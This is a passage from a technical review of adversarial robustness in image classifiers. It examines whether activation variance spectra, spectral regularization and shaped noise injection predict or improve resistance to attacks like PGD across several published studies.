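Their fit also stops at component 999, while the theorem concerns what happens as $n$ goes to infinity. In a finite layer the variance eventually drops to exactly zero, which is faster than any power law. A measured exponent can therefore suggest how sensitive a layer is, but it can't classify the layer's code as smooth or non-smooth.

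The theorem shows that a smooth code must have fast decay, but a code with fast decay need not be smooth. For example, a layer might have only one activation that varies, equal to +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. All the variance then lies in a single component, so the decay is about as fast as it can be, yet an arbitrarily small change to an input near zero can flip the activation.

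*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) attributes the weak robustness of end-to-end trained networks to a variance spectrum that decays more slowly than in networks trained with the paper's own method. This explanation may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because both kinds of network are finite and fast decay wouldn't guarantee robustness.

The theorem is also difficult to apply to networks with many layers because it treats everything between the image and the recorded activations as one function. Nassar and colleagues note that it gives no rule for the spectrum of the layers in between, which include Conv1 when the question is about the network's output.

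### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Principal component variances are averages over images, and the smoothness in the theorem is also a mean-square property. In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022) used the critical exponent to explain why their model of mouse visual cortex kept working when they added noise to the images and to the network. Averages suit that question, but an attacker looks for the most damaging change.

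An average over images can hide places where a layer greatly stretches small changes. Suppose a layer stretches small changes by a factor of 1 at 9,999 images out of 10,000 and by a factor of 100 at the last one. The mean squared stretch is only about 2. Large stretching at a single image hardly matters, because robust accuracy is also an average over images. But it matters a great deal if it occurs a short distance from many images, at points that clean data never reach but an attack can.

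Averages over directions also hide how much a layer stretches its most sensitive direction. For example, suppose two linear layers each receive the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. The first stretches every direction by a factor of 1. The second stretches one direction by a factor of 55.4 and erases all the others. The squared factors add up to 3,072 in both layers, so random noise of length $\epsilon$ moves the activations by a root-mean-square distance of $\epsilon$ in both. But an attack of length $\epsilon$ can move them by at most $\epsilon$ in the first layer and $55.4\,\epsilon$ in the second.

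*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes a general form of the worst case. For a differentiable function $f$ with Jacobian $J$, the matrix that describes its response to small changes, an attack of length at most $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \epsilon^2\,\|J\|_2^2 + O(\epsilon^3)$$

The norm $\|J\|_2$ is the most that $J$ stretches any direction. The average squared stretch over random directions depends on the sum of all the squared singular values of $J$.

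If the images vary equally in all directions, the second layer also has 100% of its variance in one component, while the first spreads its variance evenly over 3,072 components. The layer with more variance in its leading component is therefore more vulnerable, which is the opposite of Panda and Roy's ranking.

Barsbey and colleagues developed this idea for weights. They studied compressibility, which for a weight matrix $W$ means that a few singular values dominate the rest. Concentrating a fixed total weight in a few directions makes the layer more sensitive along them. Their bound on the largest stretch is

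$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon_\sigma}{1-\beta_\sigma}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here $h$ is the number of units in the layer, $k$ is the number of dominant singular values, $\epsilon_\sigma$ is the share of the total that lies in the remaining ones, and $\beta_\sigma$ describes how unequal the dominant ones are. The last factor, $\|W\|_F$, is the overall size of the weights. A four-unit layer with singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same overall size, 2, as one with singular values of 2, 0, 0 and 0, but its largest stretch is 1 instead of 2.

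Barsbey and colleagues needed the factor for overall size because compressibility doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten makes the layer ten times as sensitive but leaves its compressibility unchanged. Cumulative variance, effective dimension and the spectral exponent don't depend on scale either, so they also can't show this kind of change in sensitivity.

For example, if a layer has two inputs of equal variance and stretches both directions by 1, the leading component has 50% of the variance. Shrinking the second stretch to 1/3 raises this share to 90% and leaves the largest stretch at 1. Changing the stretches to 3 and 1 also raises the share to 90% but triples the largest stretch. If the later weights stay the same, the first change can only make the network less sensitive, while the second can make it up to three times as sensitive. This may be why concentration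 goes with robustness in Panda and Roy's networks and with vulnerability in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, where the effect persisted under adversarial training. Also, one group measured the spectrum of the activations, which depends on the images, and the other measured the spectrum of the weights, which doesn't.

### A lower bound on the smallest successful attack

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, derived a bound that shows what else robustness depends on. It concerns the adversarial distance $\Delta_x$, the Euclidean length of the smallest change that makes a network mislabel a correctly classified image $x$. They split the network into a feature map $\Phi$, which computes the last hidden activations, and a final linear layer with one row of weights $W_c$ for each class $c$. If the correct class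 is $c$ and the attack produces class $k$, then

$$\Delta_x \;\ge\; \frac{\theta_x\,\|\Phi(x)\|_2}{\max_{y \in B(x,R)} \|\nabla\Phi(y)\|_2}, \qquad \theta_x = \frac{(W_c - W_k)\,\Phi(x)}{\|W_c - W_k\|_2\,\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

The bound follows from two limits. On the clean image, class $c$ outscores class $k$ by $(W_c - W_k)\Phi(x)$, and the attack has to remove this lead. Moving the activations by a distance $m$ removes at most $\|W_c - W_k\|_2 \cdot m$ of it. Changing the image by a length $\|\delta\|$ moves the activations by at most $\|\delta\|$ times the feature map's largest stretch factor. Combining the two limits and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the bound.

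$\theta_x$ is the cosine of the angle between the activations and $W_c - W_k$, the weights that favour class $c$ over class $k$. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are nearly at right angles. The second term, $\|\Phi(x)\|_2$, is the length of the activation vector. The product of the two terms is the distance in activation space from the activations to the boundary between the classes.

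The denominator is the largest factor by which the feature map stretches distances anywhere within a distance $R$ of the image. Measuring the stretch only at the image would miss steep places nearby that gradient masking can hide.

The bound covers only attacks of length up to $R$, so the guarantee is the smaller of $R$ and the smallest right-hand side over all wrong classes $k$. Choosing $R$ is a compromise because raising it covers larger attacks but may bring steeper places into the maximum.

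On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every colour value has a Euclidean length of 1.74. If both $R$ and the right-hand side exceeded 1.74 for an image, no attack within the usual budget could change its label. A small value doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the derivation assumes that the attack achieves the largest possible stretch and that the stretched change points straight at the boundary.

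Doubling all the activations doubles both $\|\Phi(x)\|_2$ and the stretch, so the bound stays the same. The bound compares movement with the distance to the class boundary, which neither the cosine distance nor the displacement relative to other clean images does.

Yang and colleagues wanted a training penalty rather than a diagnostic. They were interested in feature maps that are trained first and combined with a new final layer later. Since $\theta_x$ depends on that new layer, it cannot be controlled during the first stage, so they concentrated on the denominator. Because searching the whole neighbourhood takes too much computation, they considered only the stretch at the image, then replaced that with the product of the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weights. Their final penalty is the sum of the squares of these singular values. In one remark they write that increasing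 the stretch encourages robustness, but this contradicts their own bound and is presumably a slip.

In MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty increased the average adversarial distance more, and reduced accuracy less, than a penalty that also included the final layer. The advantage remained when the final layer was replaced with a new one fitted to the same features. These distances came from an attack, which can overestimate the smallest successful change but never underestimate it.

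### The same variance with different robustness

In a toy example, each image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In every clean image, $x_1$ is 1 or −1 and $x_2$ is 0. A layer outputs the activations $(x_1, a x_2)$, and the network adds them to get a score whose sign is the label. Since $x_2$ is 0 in every clean image, $a$ has no effect on clean activations. An attack moves each number by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, turning the image (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.1).

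| | $a = 0.1$ | $a = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clean variance in the first component | 100% | 100% |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the clean image | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the attacked image | 0.89 | −9.1 |
| Largest stretch of the layer | 1 | 100 |
| Yang and colleagues' lower bound | 0.71 | 0.0071 |
| Length of the smallest successful change | 0.995 | 0.010 |

These networks have identical clean activations, so no statistic of those activations can distinguish them. The bound differs between them because the stretch in its denominator differs.

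In a linear layer, such as Conv1 before the ReLU, the covariance of the activations is $W C W^\top$, where $C$ is the covariance of the images. It therefore weights the layer's sensitivity to each direction by how much the images vary along that direction. But an attacker can use the perturbation budget in any direction, including one along which the images never vary.

Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, but this variation may not help much. If $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0, the first component still has 99.0% of the variance for $a = 100$, compared with almost 100% for $a = 0.1$. This difference of one percentage point would be easy to overlook, even though one network withstands the attack and the other fails badly.

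Comparing clean and attacked activations can reveal the problem. The attack moves the activations by 0.10 in the first network and by 10.0 in the second. But projecting the attacked activations onto the components of the clean ones keeps only the first coordinate, which goes from 1 to 0.9 in both networks, and the cosine distance is 0 in both. A distance computed from clean components can therefore miss the same problem as variance.

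### The same distance with different robustness

Now suppose the activations are recorded in full, and an attack moves them from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1). The Euclidean distance is 0.1 and the cosine distance is about 0.005. The remaining layers compute a score as a weighted sum of the activations.

| Later weights | Score of the clean image | Score of the attacked image | Distance from the clean activations to the boundary |
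|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 20) | 1 | −1 | 0.05 |

The distance to the boundary is ten times the activations' movement in the first network and half their movement in the second. The difference appears in Yang and colleagues' bound as the cosine $\theta_x$, which is 1 for the first network and 0.05 for the second. Dividing the movement by the typical distance between clean images, as Ismalej and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish the networks if their clean activations are the same. Ismalej and colleagues also point out that accuracy under attack measures only whether an image crossed a boundary.

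Attacking each network separately gives the same result, so the result isn't caused by using a poor attack on the first network, whose score doesn't depend on the second activation. Suppose each attacker can move the activations by 0.1 in any direction. The best attack lowers the first network's score to 0.9 and the second network's score to −1.0, but the Euclidean distance is 0.1 in both cases. So switching from black-box to white-box attacks may improve the measurement, but it doesn't provide the missing information about the later layers.

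### Sensitivity off the data and through the later layers

The two examples suggest that a measure has to cover directions in which clean images hardly vary and weight each movement of the activations by its effect on the class scores. One way to do this weighting is to compute the gradient $g$ of the correct class's lead with respect to the recorded activations. If an attack moves the activations by $\Delta$, the lead changes by approximately $g \cdot \Delta$. In the last example, this change is 0 for the first network and −2 for the second. The lead was 1 in both, so only the second network changes its label.

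Later layers can also make a large movement harmless. Tatsukawa and Teramae studied a code with power-law variance and noise in both the input and the activations. They calculated its Fisher information, which limits how precisely any unbiased decoder can recover the input. Above the critical exponent, the Fisher information decreases as the exponent rises. Below it, the Fisher information stays constant at $1/\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the input noise, even though the code is no longer differentiable and changes sharply when the input changes slightly.

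They attribute this to the coarse, low-frequency components, which remain usable, so a suitable decoder can rely on them. When they removed the high-frequency activations first, precision hardly changed until only a few activations were left. Removing the low-frequency ones first reduced it much sooner. The result shows that a sensitive layer need not make the whole system fragile, but it concerns random noise and the best possible decoder. A trained network may rely on the fine components that an attacker can exploit.

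A gradient computed at the clean image covers all directions and all later layers, but only for very small changes. Covering a full attack budget requires either searching the neighbourhood for steeper places, as PGD does, or using an upper limit on the stretch that holds everywhere. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives such a limit, but Barsbey and colleagues call it overly pessimistic because the most sensitive directions of successive layers rarely line up. They add alignment terms to correct for this.

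The correction can be large. Suppose one layer stretches the first of two directions by 2 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the largest stretches is 4, but the two layers together stretch every direction by 2. With 18 such alternating layers, the product is 262,144 and the true stretch is 512.

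## Experiments that alter the activations: imposed spectra and injected noise

PGD training changes weights throughout a network, which changes both its variance spectrum and its sensitivity. Comparing a PGD-trained network with a standard one therefore can't show that the spectrum causes the difference in sensitivity. Testing that requires deliberately altering the spectrum and then attacking the network, as Nassar and colleagues did in 2020 with small networks for MNIST. Their method also changes the weights, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the spectrum, but it comes much closer than the comparison does.

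### A penalty that pushes variance toward 1/n

During training, Nassar and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for each layer whose spectrum they want to change:

$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=\tau}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right]$$

Here $\lambda_n$ is the variance along component $n$, $N$ is the number of units in the layer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $\gamma_n$ starts at the layer's own variance for component $\tau$ and falls as $1/n$, with $\tau = 10$ in all the experiments. The first nine components are not penalized because the mouse recordings of Stringer and colleagues followed a power law only from about the tenth.

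Suppose component 10 has a variance of 0.5, so the target for component 20 is 0.25. If component 20 has a variance of 0.375, which is 1.5 times the target, it adds 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 to the sum. If its variance is 0.125, which is half the target, it adds only 0.25. The penalty is larger when variance falls too slowly because the theorem about smooth codes rules out slow decay.

Nassar and colleagues compute the components once per epoch from the full training set, because recomputing them for every batch would take too long. They then measure each batch's variance along these fixed directions. A batch has to contain more images than the layer has units, so they use 1.5 times as many images as the widest layer has units. For Conv1 of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this rule would require batches of about 98,000 images, nearly twice the size of the training set. Repeating the experiment on Panda and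 Roy's networks would therefore require changing the method.

### Spreading the variance made a one-layer network more robust

The simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 units. With the penalty, its spectrum followed 1/n closely, and it was significantly more accurate than the standard network under FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks. Nassar and colleagues concede that the results fall far short of those from the best defences, but the network had never trained on an attacked image.

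This result goes against Panda and Roy's ranking. The penalised network had a much higher effective dimension than the standard one, so robustness rose as variance moved out of the leading components. A 1/n spectrum isn't especially concentrated. If all 2,000 components follow it exactly, the first 100 carry 63% of the variance.

The result also doesn't straightforwardly confirm the theorem. The standard network's lower effective dimension suggests that its variance already fell faster than 1/n over much of the spectrum. The theorem is about the harm from slow decay, and it gives no reason to expect that slowing the decay would help.

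### Three layers and a convolutional network

Nassar and colleagues then trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. Their convolutional network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units. They also tried two other changes, whitening and Jacobian regularisation, which appear in the table and are explained below.

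| Network | Change during training | Robustness compared with the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1/n penalty | higher |
| Three hidden layers | 1/n penalty on the last | about the same |
| Three hidden layers | 1/n penalty on all | higher |
| Three hidden layers | second layer whitened | lower |
| Three hidden layers | second layer whitened, 1/n penalty on the last | lower |
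| Three hidden layers | Jacobian regularisation | highest |
| Convolutional | 1/n penalty on the last hidden layer | higher |
| Convolutional | 1/n penalty on all hidden layers | higher, much as with the last only |
| Convolutional | Jacobian regularisation | highest |

In the fully connected network, penalising only the last hidden layer did not improve robustness. Penalising all three layers did, although the spectra of the earlier layers moved toward 1/n without reaching it. In the convolutional network, penalising the last layer was enough to improve robustness, and extending the penalty to the convolutional layers added little. These results do not suggest that the spectrum matters most in the first convolutional layer.

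Each result comes from three random starting points, and the main comparisons show the best of three penalty strengths, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. All the experiments use a target exponent of 1. Without networks pushed toward exponents of 0.5 or 2, we can't tell whether 1/n is special or any moderate spreading of the variance would have worked.

### Breaking the middle layer

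The theorem treats everything before the recorded layer as one function, which might suggest that only the last hidden layer's spectrum matters. To test this, Nassar and colleagues whitened the activations $x$ of the second hidden layer:

$$\tilde{x} = R^{-1}(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation and $R$ is a triangular matrix with $RR^\top$ equal to the covariance. After this step, every direction has variance 1, so the spectrum is flat. The fully connected network became less robust than the standard one. Adding the penalty to the third hidden layer gave that layer a 1/n tail but didn't restore the lost robustness.

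This is good evidence that a healthy-looking spectrum in one layer can hide a problem in another. It is weaker evidence that the flat spectrum was the problem, because whitening also stretches low-variance directions. It scales a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so if an attack moves the activations slightly along a direction with a variance of 0.0001, whitening multiplies the movement by 100. The next layer can learn to shrink these directions again, but ordinary training on clean images doesn't force it to.

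### More robust without a 1/n spectrum

Jacobian regularisation leaves the spectrum alone and penalises the loss gradient with respect to the image:

$$\frac{\beta_J}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left\|\frac{\partial L(x_i, y_i)}{\partial x_i}\right\|_2^2$$

$B$ is the number of images in the batch, and the strength $\beta_J$ was 0.01. This penalty made both deeper architectures more robust to attacks than the spectral penalty did, and the resulting spectra did not follow 1/n.

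FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient that this penalty shrinks, so its advantage is expected. Small gradients can also make an attack fail when the network isn't robust, and the comparison includes no black-box attack to check for this. Under random noise, the advantage narrowed, and in the convolutional network the spectral penalty performed better. This fits the difference between average and worst-case sensitivity.

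Nassar and colleagues conclude that networks with a 1/n spectrum are robust, but that robust networks need not have one. Their Jacobian results support the second claim. The first is too strong, because penalising only the last layer of the fully connected network made its spectrum 1/n without making the network more robust, and the whitened network stayed fragile despite its 1/n tail. A 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, though the experiments do show that pushing a network's spectrum toward 1/n can help, at least on MNIST.

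### Limiting the largest stretch

The penalty of Yang and colleagues is also called a spectral regulariser, but it limits how much each hidden layer's weights can stretch their input and sets no target for the variance of the activations. They tested it on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, which makes it more relevant to Panda and Roy's networks than the MNIST work. They measured robustness with the tangent attack, a black-box method that uses only the predicted labels. It finds a misclassified point on the class boundary and repeatedly moves it closer to the original image. Across ten random starting points, the penalty increased both clean accuracy and the average length of the smallest change the attack found. Most of the gain came from images that had been close to a boundary. A penalty that also covered the final layer did about as well.

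Including the final layer in the penalty made more difference in a toy network with eight hidden units. Penalizing all layers mostly shrank the final weights and hardly moved the class boundary, while penalizing only the hidden layer widened the margin. Shrinking the final weights can leave the boundary in place because halving all of them, for example, halves every class score without changing the predicted labels.

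The transfer experiments gave the clearest result. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with or without the penalty, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. All of them reached about 96% clean accuracy, but their robustness differed widely. The best combination used the penalty only during ImageNet training. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness. In self-supervised learning, where the network first trains without labels, the average gain was small.

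Panda and Roy associate robustness with a larger share of the variance in the leading component. Penalizing the largest stretch can also lower that share, because stretching one direction more than the others can raise it. So we can't assume that a robust network will have concentrated variance.

### Power laws in locally trained networks

Other studies change the training method and then measure the resulting spectrum. In local learning, each layer learns from its own classifier instead of from an error signal passed back from the output. Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained eight-layer networks this way on MNIST. Each layer had 200 units and its own fixed random classifier.

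The researchers fitted the spectral exponent to the first ten components, which carried more than 95% of the variance. The exponent was below 1 in the first layer and grew with depth. The deeper layers also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers disturbed their inputs. As random noise grew stronger, accuracy and the exponent fell together, and in the first three layers the relation was nearly linear ($R^2$ above 0.99). Under FGSM, accuracy no longer rose steadily with the exponent.

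The near-perfect fit is only weak evidence that a large exponent protects a network. Jiang and colleagues measured the exponent on the disturbed activations. Adding random noise to a layer's input tends to spread variance over more components, and it also lowers accuracy. The exponent and accuracy would then fall together even if neither affected the other.

The noise also entered at each layer's input, with the same absolute size at every layer. It would have little effect on a deeper layer with larger inputs, which is the weakness Goodfellow and colleagues found when they disturbed hidden layers. An attack on the image would instead have passed through all the earlier layers and might have grown on the way.

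*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* trains three hidden layers of 1,000 units one at a time. Alongside a classification loss, each layer has a term that holds the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value:

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right|$$

Here $d_F$ is the sum of squared distances between images of different classes, $d_B$ is the same sum for images within a class, and $\alpha$ is the chosen ratio, not the spectral exponent. The resulting networks were more accurate under FGSM and random noise than a network with the same architecture and ordinary end-to-end training. Robustness increased with depth. The paper's first version, from September 2025, gives two exponents per layer because no single power law fitted the whole spectrum.

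| Hidden layer | Exponent of the leading components | Exponent of the later components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 2.11 |

The third layer was the most robust, and its spectrum decayed slowest in both parts. In the networks of Jiang and colleagues, the leading components decayed fastest in the deeper, more robust layers. The two studies used different training objectives and may have fitted the exponent over different ranges, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But together they give little reason to infer robustness from an exponent.

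The 2025 paper attributes its pattern to the flat leading part of the spectrum increasing coding capacity and the steep tail making the code smooth. This may be true, but because the explanation treats both slow and fast decay as beneficial, it is hard to test without changing one part of the spectrum at a time. The better accuracy under attack could just as well come from the wider separation between classes, which the training rewards directly.

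### Earlier ways to add noise or variance inside a network

Researchers have also tried to make activations robust by disturbing them during training. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier methods in its introduction. Parametric noise injection (2018) adds independent noise to activations or weights. Coloured noise injection (2020) learns noise that is correlated across weights. Another group put fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex, with random firing, in front of a convolutional network.

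The weight map layer, first published in 2019, adds no noise at all, but its inventors explain it in terms of activation variance. Amer and Maul (2020), in *Weight Map Layer for Noise and Adversarial Attack Robustness*, multiply every position of a feature map by its own learned weight and then combine neighbouring values with a fixed filter. Multiplying an activation $x$ by a weight $w$ changes its variance to

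$$\text{Var}(wx) = w^2\,\text{Var}(x)$$

Amer and Maul suggest that the layer gives important features large weights, so that these features vary more during training and the network learns to tolerate the variation. However, multiplying an activation by 3 triples both the useful signal and the disturbance, so their ratio stays the same. Amer and Maul did not test their explanation separately.

The layer mostly helped against random noise. Under FGSM, one variant improved a small convolutional network on MNIST, but ResNets with the layer were no more robust than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the layer raised a ResNet's clean error from 32% to 38–39%.

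### Noise shaped by the effect of an attack

Preble and colleagues asked whether noise protects a network better if it has the same shape as the changes that attacks cause. Their main network had three convolutional and three fully connected layers and classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Record a layer's activations for clean images, $x_L$, and for modified versions of the same images, $x'_L$, and compute the covariance of the differences $x'_L - x_L$.
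3. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer's activations.
4. Freeze all layers up to and including the noisy one and retrain the later layers on clean images.

Freezing prevents the network from escaping the noise by making its activations larger.

The covariance contains more information than the distance between clean and attacked activations. If the differences average to zero, the sum of its diagonal entries is the mean squared Euclidean distance that the attack moves the activations. The remaining entries describe the directions of movement. Preble and colleagues rescaled the noise to a fixed average variance per activation and compared three forms of covariance. Full-covariance noise keeps all the correlations, diagonal noise keeps only the separate variance of each activation, and identity noise has the same variance for every activation and no correlations.

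The accuracies below were measured under attack, with noise in the second convolutional layer and an average variance of 2.0. The attack budget is 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 41/255, which is far larger than the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD (adjusts its own step size) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
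| Square (black-box) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

(The paper's text gives 55% for AutoPGD at a budget of 0.166. That equals its figure for a budget of 0.10 and is presumably a slip.)

The shape of the noise can matter even when its total variance is fixed. Suppose two classes lie at −1 and 1 along one direction, and a second direction is irrelevant to the label. Identity noise with a variance of 2 in each direction pushes 24% of the points across the midpoint between the classes. If the noise instead has a variance of 0.1 along the first direction and 3.9 along the second, fewer than 0.1% cross it.

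Preble and colleagues had this benefit in mind, but noise copied from attacks can't fully provide it. A successful attack moves activations across the boundary, so some of the copied noise must also point toward the boundary. Consistent with this, the retrained networks had a higher training loss with full-covariance noise from attacks than with the other two shapes, and stronger noise reduced clean accuracy. Part of the gain may therefore come from something closer to adversarial training, in which the later layers are trained on activations displaced roughly as an attack would displace them.

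### Where plain noise does better

The advantage of correlated noise depends on the layer. Under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.10, with the same average variance of 2.0, correlated noise performed better at one of the first two convolutional layers and worse at the other.

| Noise | In the first convolutional layer | In the second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 49% | 54% |
| Diagonal | 56% | 37% |
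| Identity | 50% | 26% |

In the first layer, identity noise did as well as full-covariance noise, and diagonal noise did better than both. Diagonal noise reached 56%, slightly above the best result for the second layer. At this budget, a network can therefore do well without correlated noise if the noise is injected early enough. Full-covariance noise was best in the first layer only at the largest budget, 0.2. Preble and colleagues suggest that attacks may affect individual units in the first layer rather than combinations of units, but they haven't tested this.

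Noise in the fully connected layers helped least. Early layers were the best place to add noise against attacks, but for motion blur the best place was the third convolutional layer, where full-covariance noise again beat the other shapes. Preble and colleagues leave open whether the best layer for noise is the one where an attack moves the activations furthest. Testing this would show whether the distance between clean and attacked activations can at least be used to choose where to add noise.

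Simpler noise also worked better against weak attacks. With noise in the second layer, full-covariance noise was best only for attack budgets above 0.04. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the image generally protected better against weak and moderate attacks than adding noise to a hidden layer. Combining the two could protect better than either alone, especially against strong attacks, though the shape of the hidden-layer noise mattered less when they were combined.

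### Noise shaped without an attack

A covariance computed from one attack also worked against others, and those from FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD were nearly interchangeable. Preble and colleagues also computed a covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise. Against AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, it gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for a covariance from AutoPGD itself. At a budget of 0.18, the Gaussian covariance did better, with 33% accuracy compared with 25%.

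The layer's own sensitivity may explain why the source matters so little. If $J$ describes how the layer responds to small changes in the image, then pixel noise with variance $\sigma^2$ produces activation differences with a covariance of about

$$\sigma^2 J J^\top$$

averaged over images. The noise is therefore largest in the directions that the earlier layers stretch most, and white-box attacks tend to use these directions too. On this reading, the useful information is in the network's sensitivity and not in the details of any attack. It also means that the method partly imitates noise added to the image, which takes less work.

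The covariances transferred poorly between other kinds of image change. Full-covariance noise matched to motion blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 30% to 64%, but noise matched to a different change usually gave little or no benefit. For elastic distortion, even the matching noise did not help.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training was still clearly better than injected noise against attacks. Under PGD at a budget of 0.1, a network whose training images were 80% attacked classified 74% of test images correctly, while one with full-covariance noise in its second layer classified 57% correctly. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, which could adjust every layer, while the noise method froze the first two. But the 57% may be too high, because Preble and colleagues don't mention averaging the attack's gradients over several draws of the noise,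 and random gradients can weaken an attack.

They also tried the method on a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, injecting noise after the first block and running each setting four times. At the best noise strength, full-covariance noise again gave significantly higher accuracy under PGD at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They didn't test a ResNet, so we still don't know how noise shaped this way would affect the networks that Panda and Roy studied.

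## Whether the measures rank larger sets of networks correctly

A measure can rank six closely related networks correctly and still fail on a larger, more varied set. Several groups have compared internal measures with resistance to attack in sets of 18 to 1,344 networks. None tested Panda and Roy's two statistics directly. The closest test uses the spectral exponent, which also describes how strongly variance concentrates in the leading components.

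### Spectral exponents in 40 ImageNet networks

Kong and colleagues first compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. At every layer they examined, the robust network had the higher exponent, so its variance fell faster and its effective dimension was lower. The exponents barely changed between random sets of 2,816 images. The difference between robust and standard networks was in the same direction as in Panda and Roy's Conv1, but even the robust networks' exponents stayed well below 1.

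They then tested 40 ImageNet networks of many architectures, 14 of which had a defence. To get one exponent per network, they used the layer whose activations best predicted recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys. They measured accuracy under 20-step white-box PGD and averaged it over three kinds of budget.

| Compared with accuracy under attack | Correlation, layer chosen by partial least squares | Correlation, layer chosen by ridge regression |
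|---|---|---|
| Spectral exponent | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Similarity to V1 in preferred stripe width | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy in predicting V1 recordings | 0.77 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.36 means the exponent accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. With the other regression method, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero (p = 0.33). Both cases used the same networks and accuracies, so even the weak relationship depends on how one chooses the layer.

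The exponent ranked networks better within a single architecture. When Kong and colleagues compared a defended network with an undefended one of the same design, the defended network generally had the higher exponent. Both findings can be true if undefended networks of different architectures have very different exponents. For example, a defence might raise the exponent from 0.4 to 0.5 in one architecture and from 0.7 to 0.8 in another. The defended network of the first architecture would still have a lower exponent than the undefended network of the second.

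The attacks were also very small, changing each pixel by at most 1/1020, or a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The mostly used limit for CIFAR-10 is 32 times larger. Kong and colleagues chose the smaller limit because larger attacks would have reduced most of the networks to chance accuracy. Much of the variation that the exponent did not explain may therefore be among undefended networks, all of which would fail under a normal attack. Larger attacks might give a stronger correlation, but this could be only because they separate defended networks from undefended ones.

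Kong and colleagues also investigated why the dimension was lower. They showed the networks patches with stripes of ten widths and recorded which width each filter responded to most. Many filters in every network responded most to the finest stripes, but fewer did in the robust networks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to macaque V1, the distribution of preferred widths scored 0.76 in the standard ResNet-50 and 0.82 in the robust one. For ResNet-18, the scores were 0.77 and 0.79, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated simulations.

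This supports the simple explanation that variance is high in the leading components because a robust network passes on less fine detail. But it doesn't show that blurring is enough to make a network robust. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which putting a fixed model of V1 in front of ordinary networks improved accuracy under small attacks, but adversarial training did better under larger ones.

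### Filters in the first layer

The weights of the first layer show more directly what adversarial training changes there. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compares the 3 × 3 filters of 71 defended networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with those of undefended networks of the same architectures.

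The differences were largest in the first layer and in the deepest layers. Standard networks had the usual varied set of first-layer filters. In almost all the robust networks, many first-layer filters used only the pixel at one position, computing a weighted sum of its three colour values.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters work as thresholds. Suppose a filter outputs a pixel's brightness minus 0.5, and the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If an attack raises a pixel from 0.30 to 0.33, the output stays at 0. If it raises a pixel from 0.80 to 0.83, the output rises by the full 0.03. Such a filter can remove an attack from some regions of an image but not from others, and plots of the activations in one robust network showed this pattern. Gavrikov and Keuper didn't measure how much accuracy under attack depends on these filters.

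Threshold filters might also explain part of Panda and Roy's result. Before the ReLU, a filter that only sums colour values outputs a greyscale copy of the image with its coarse variation intact, whereas edge filters spread the variance over more components. Replacing edge filters with threshold filters should therefore move variance into the leading components. This explanation would not require the network to have learned the data manifold any better, but nobody appears to have tested it.

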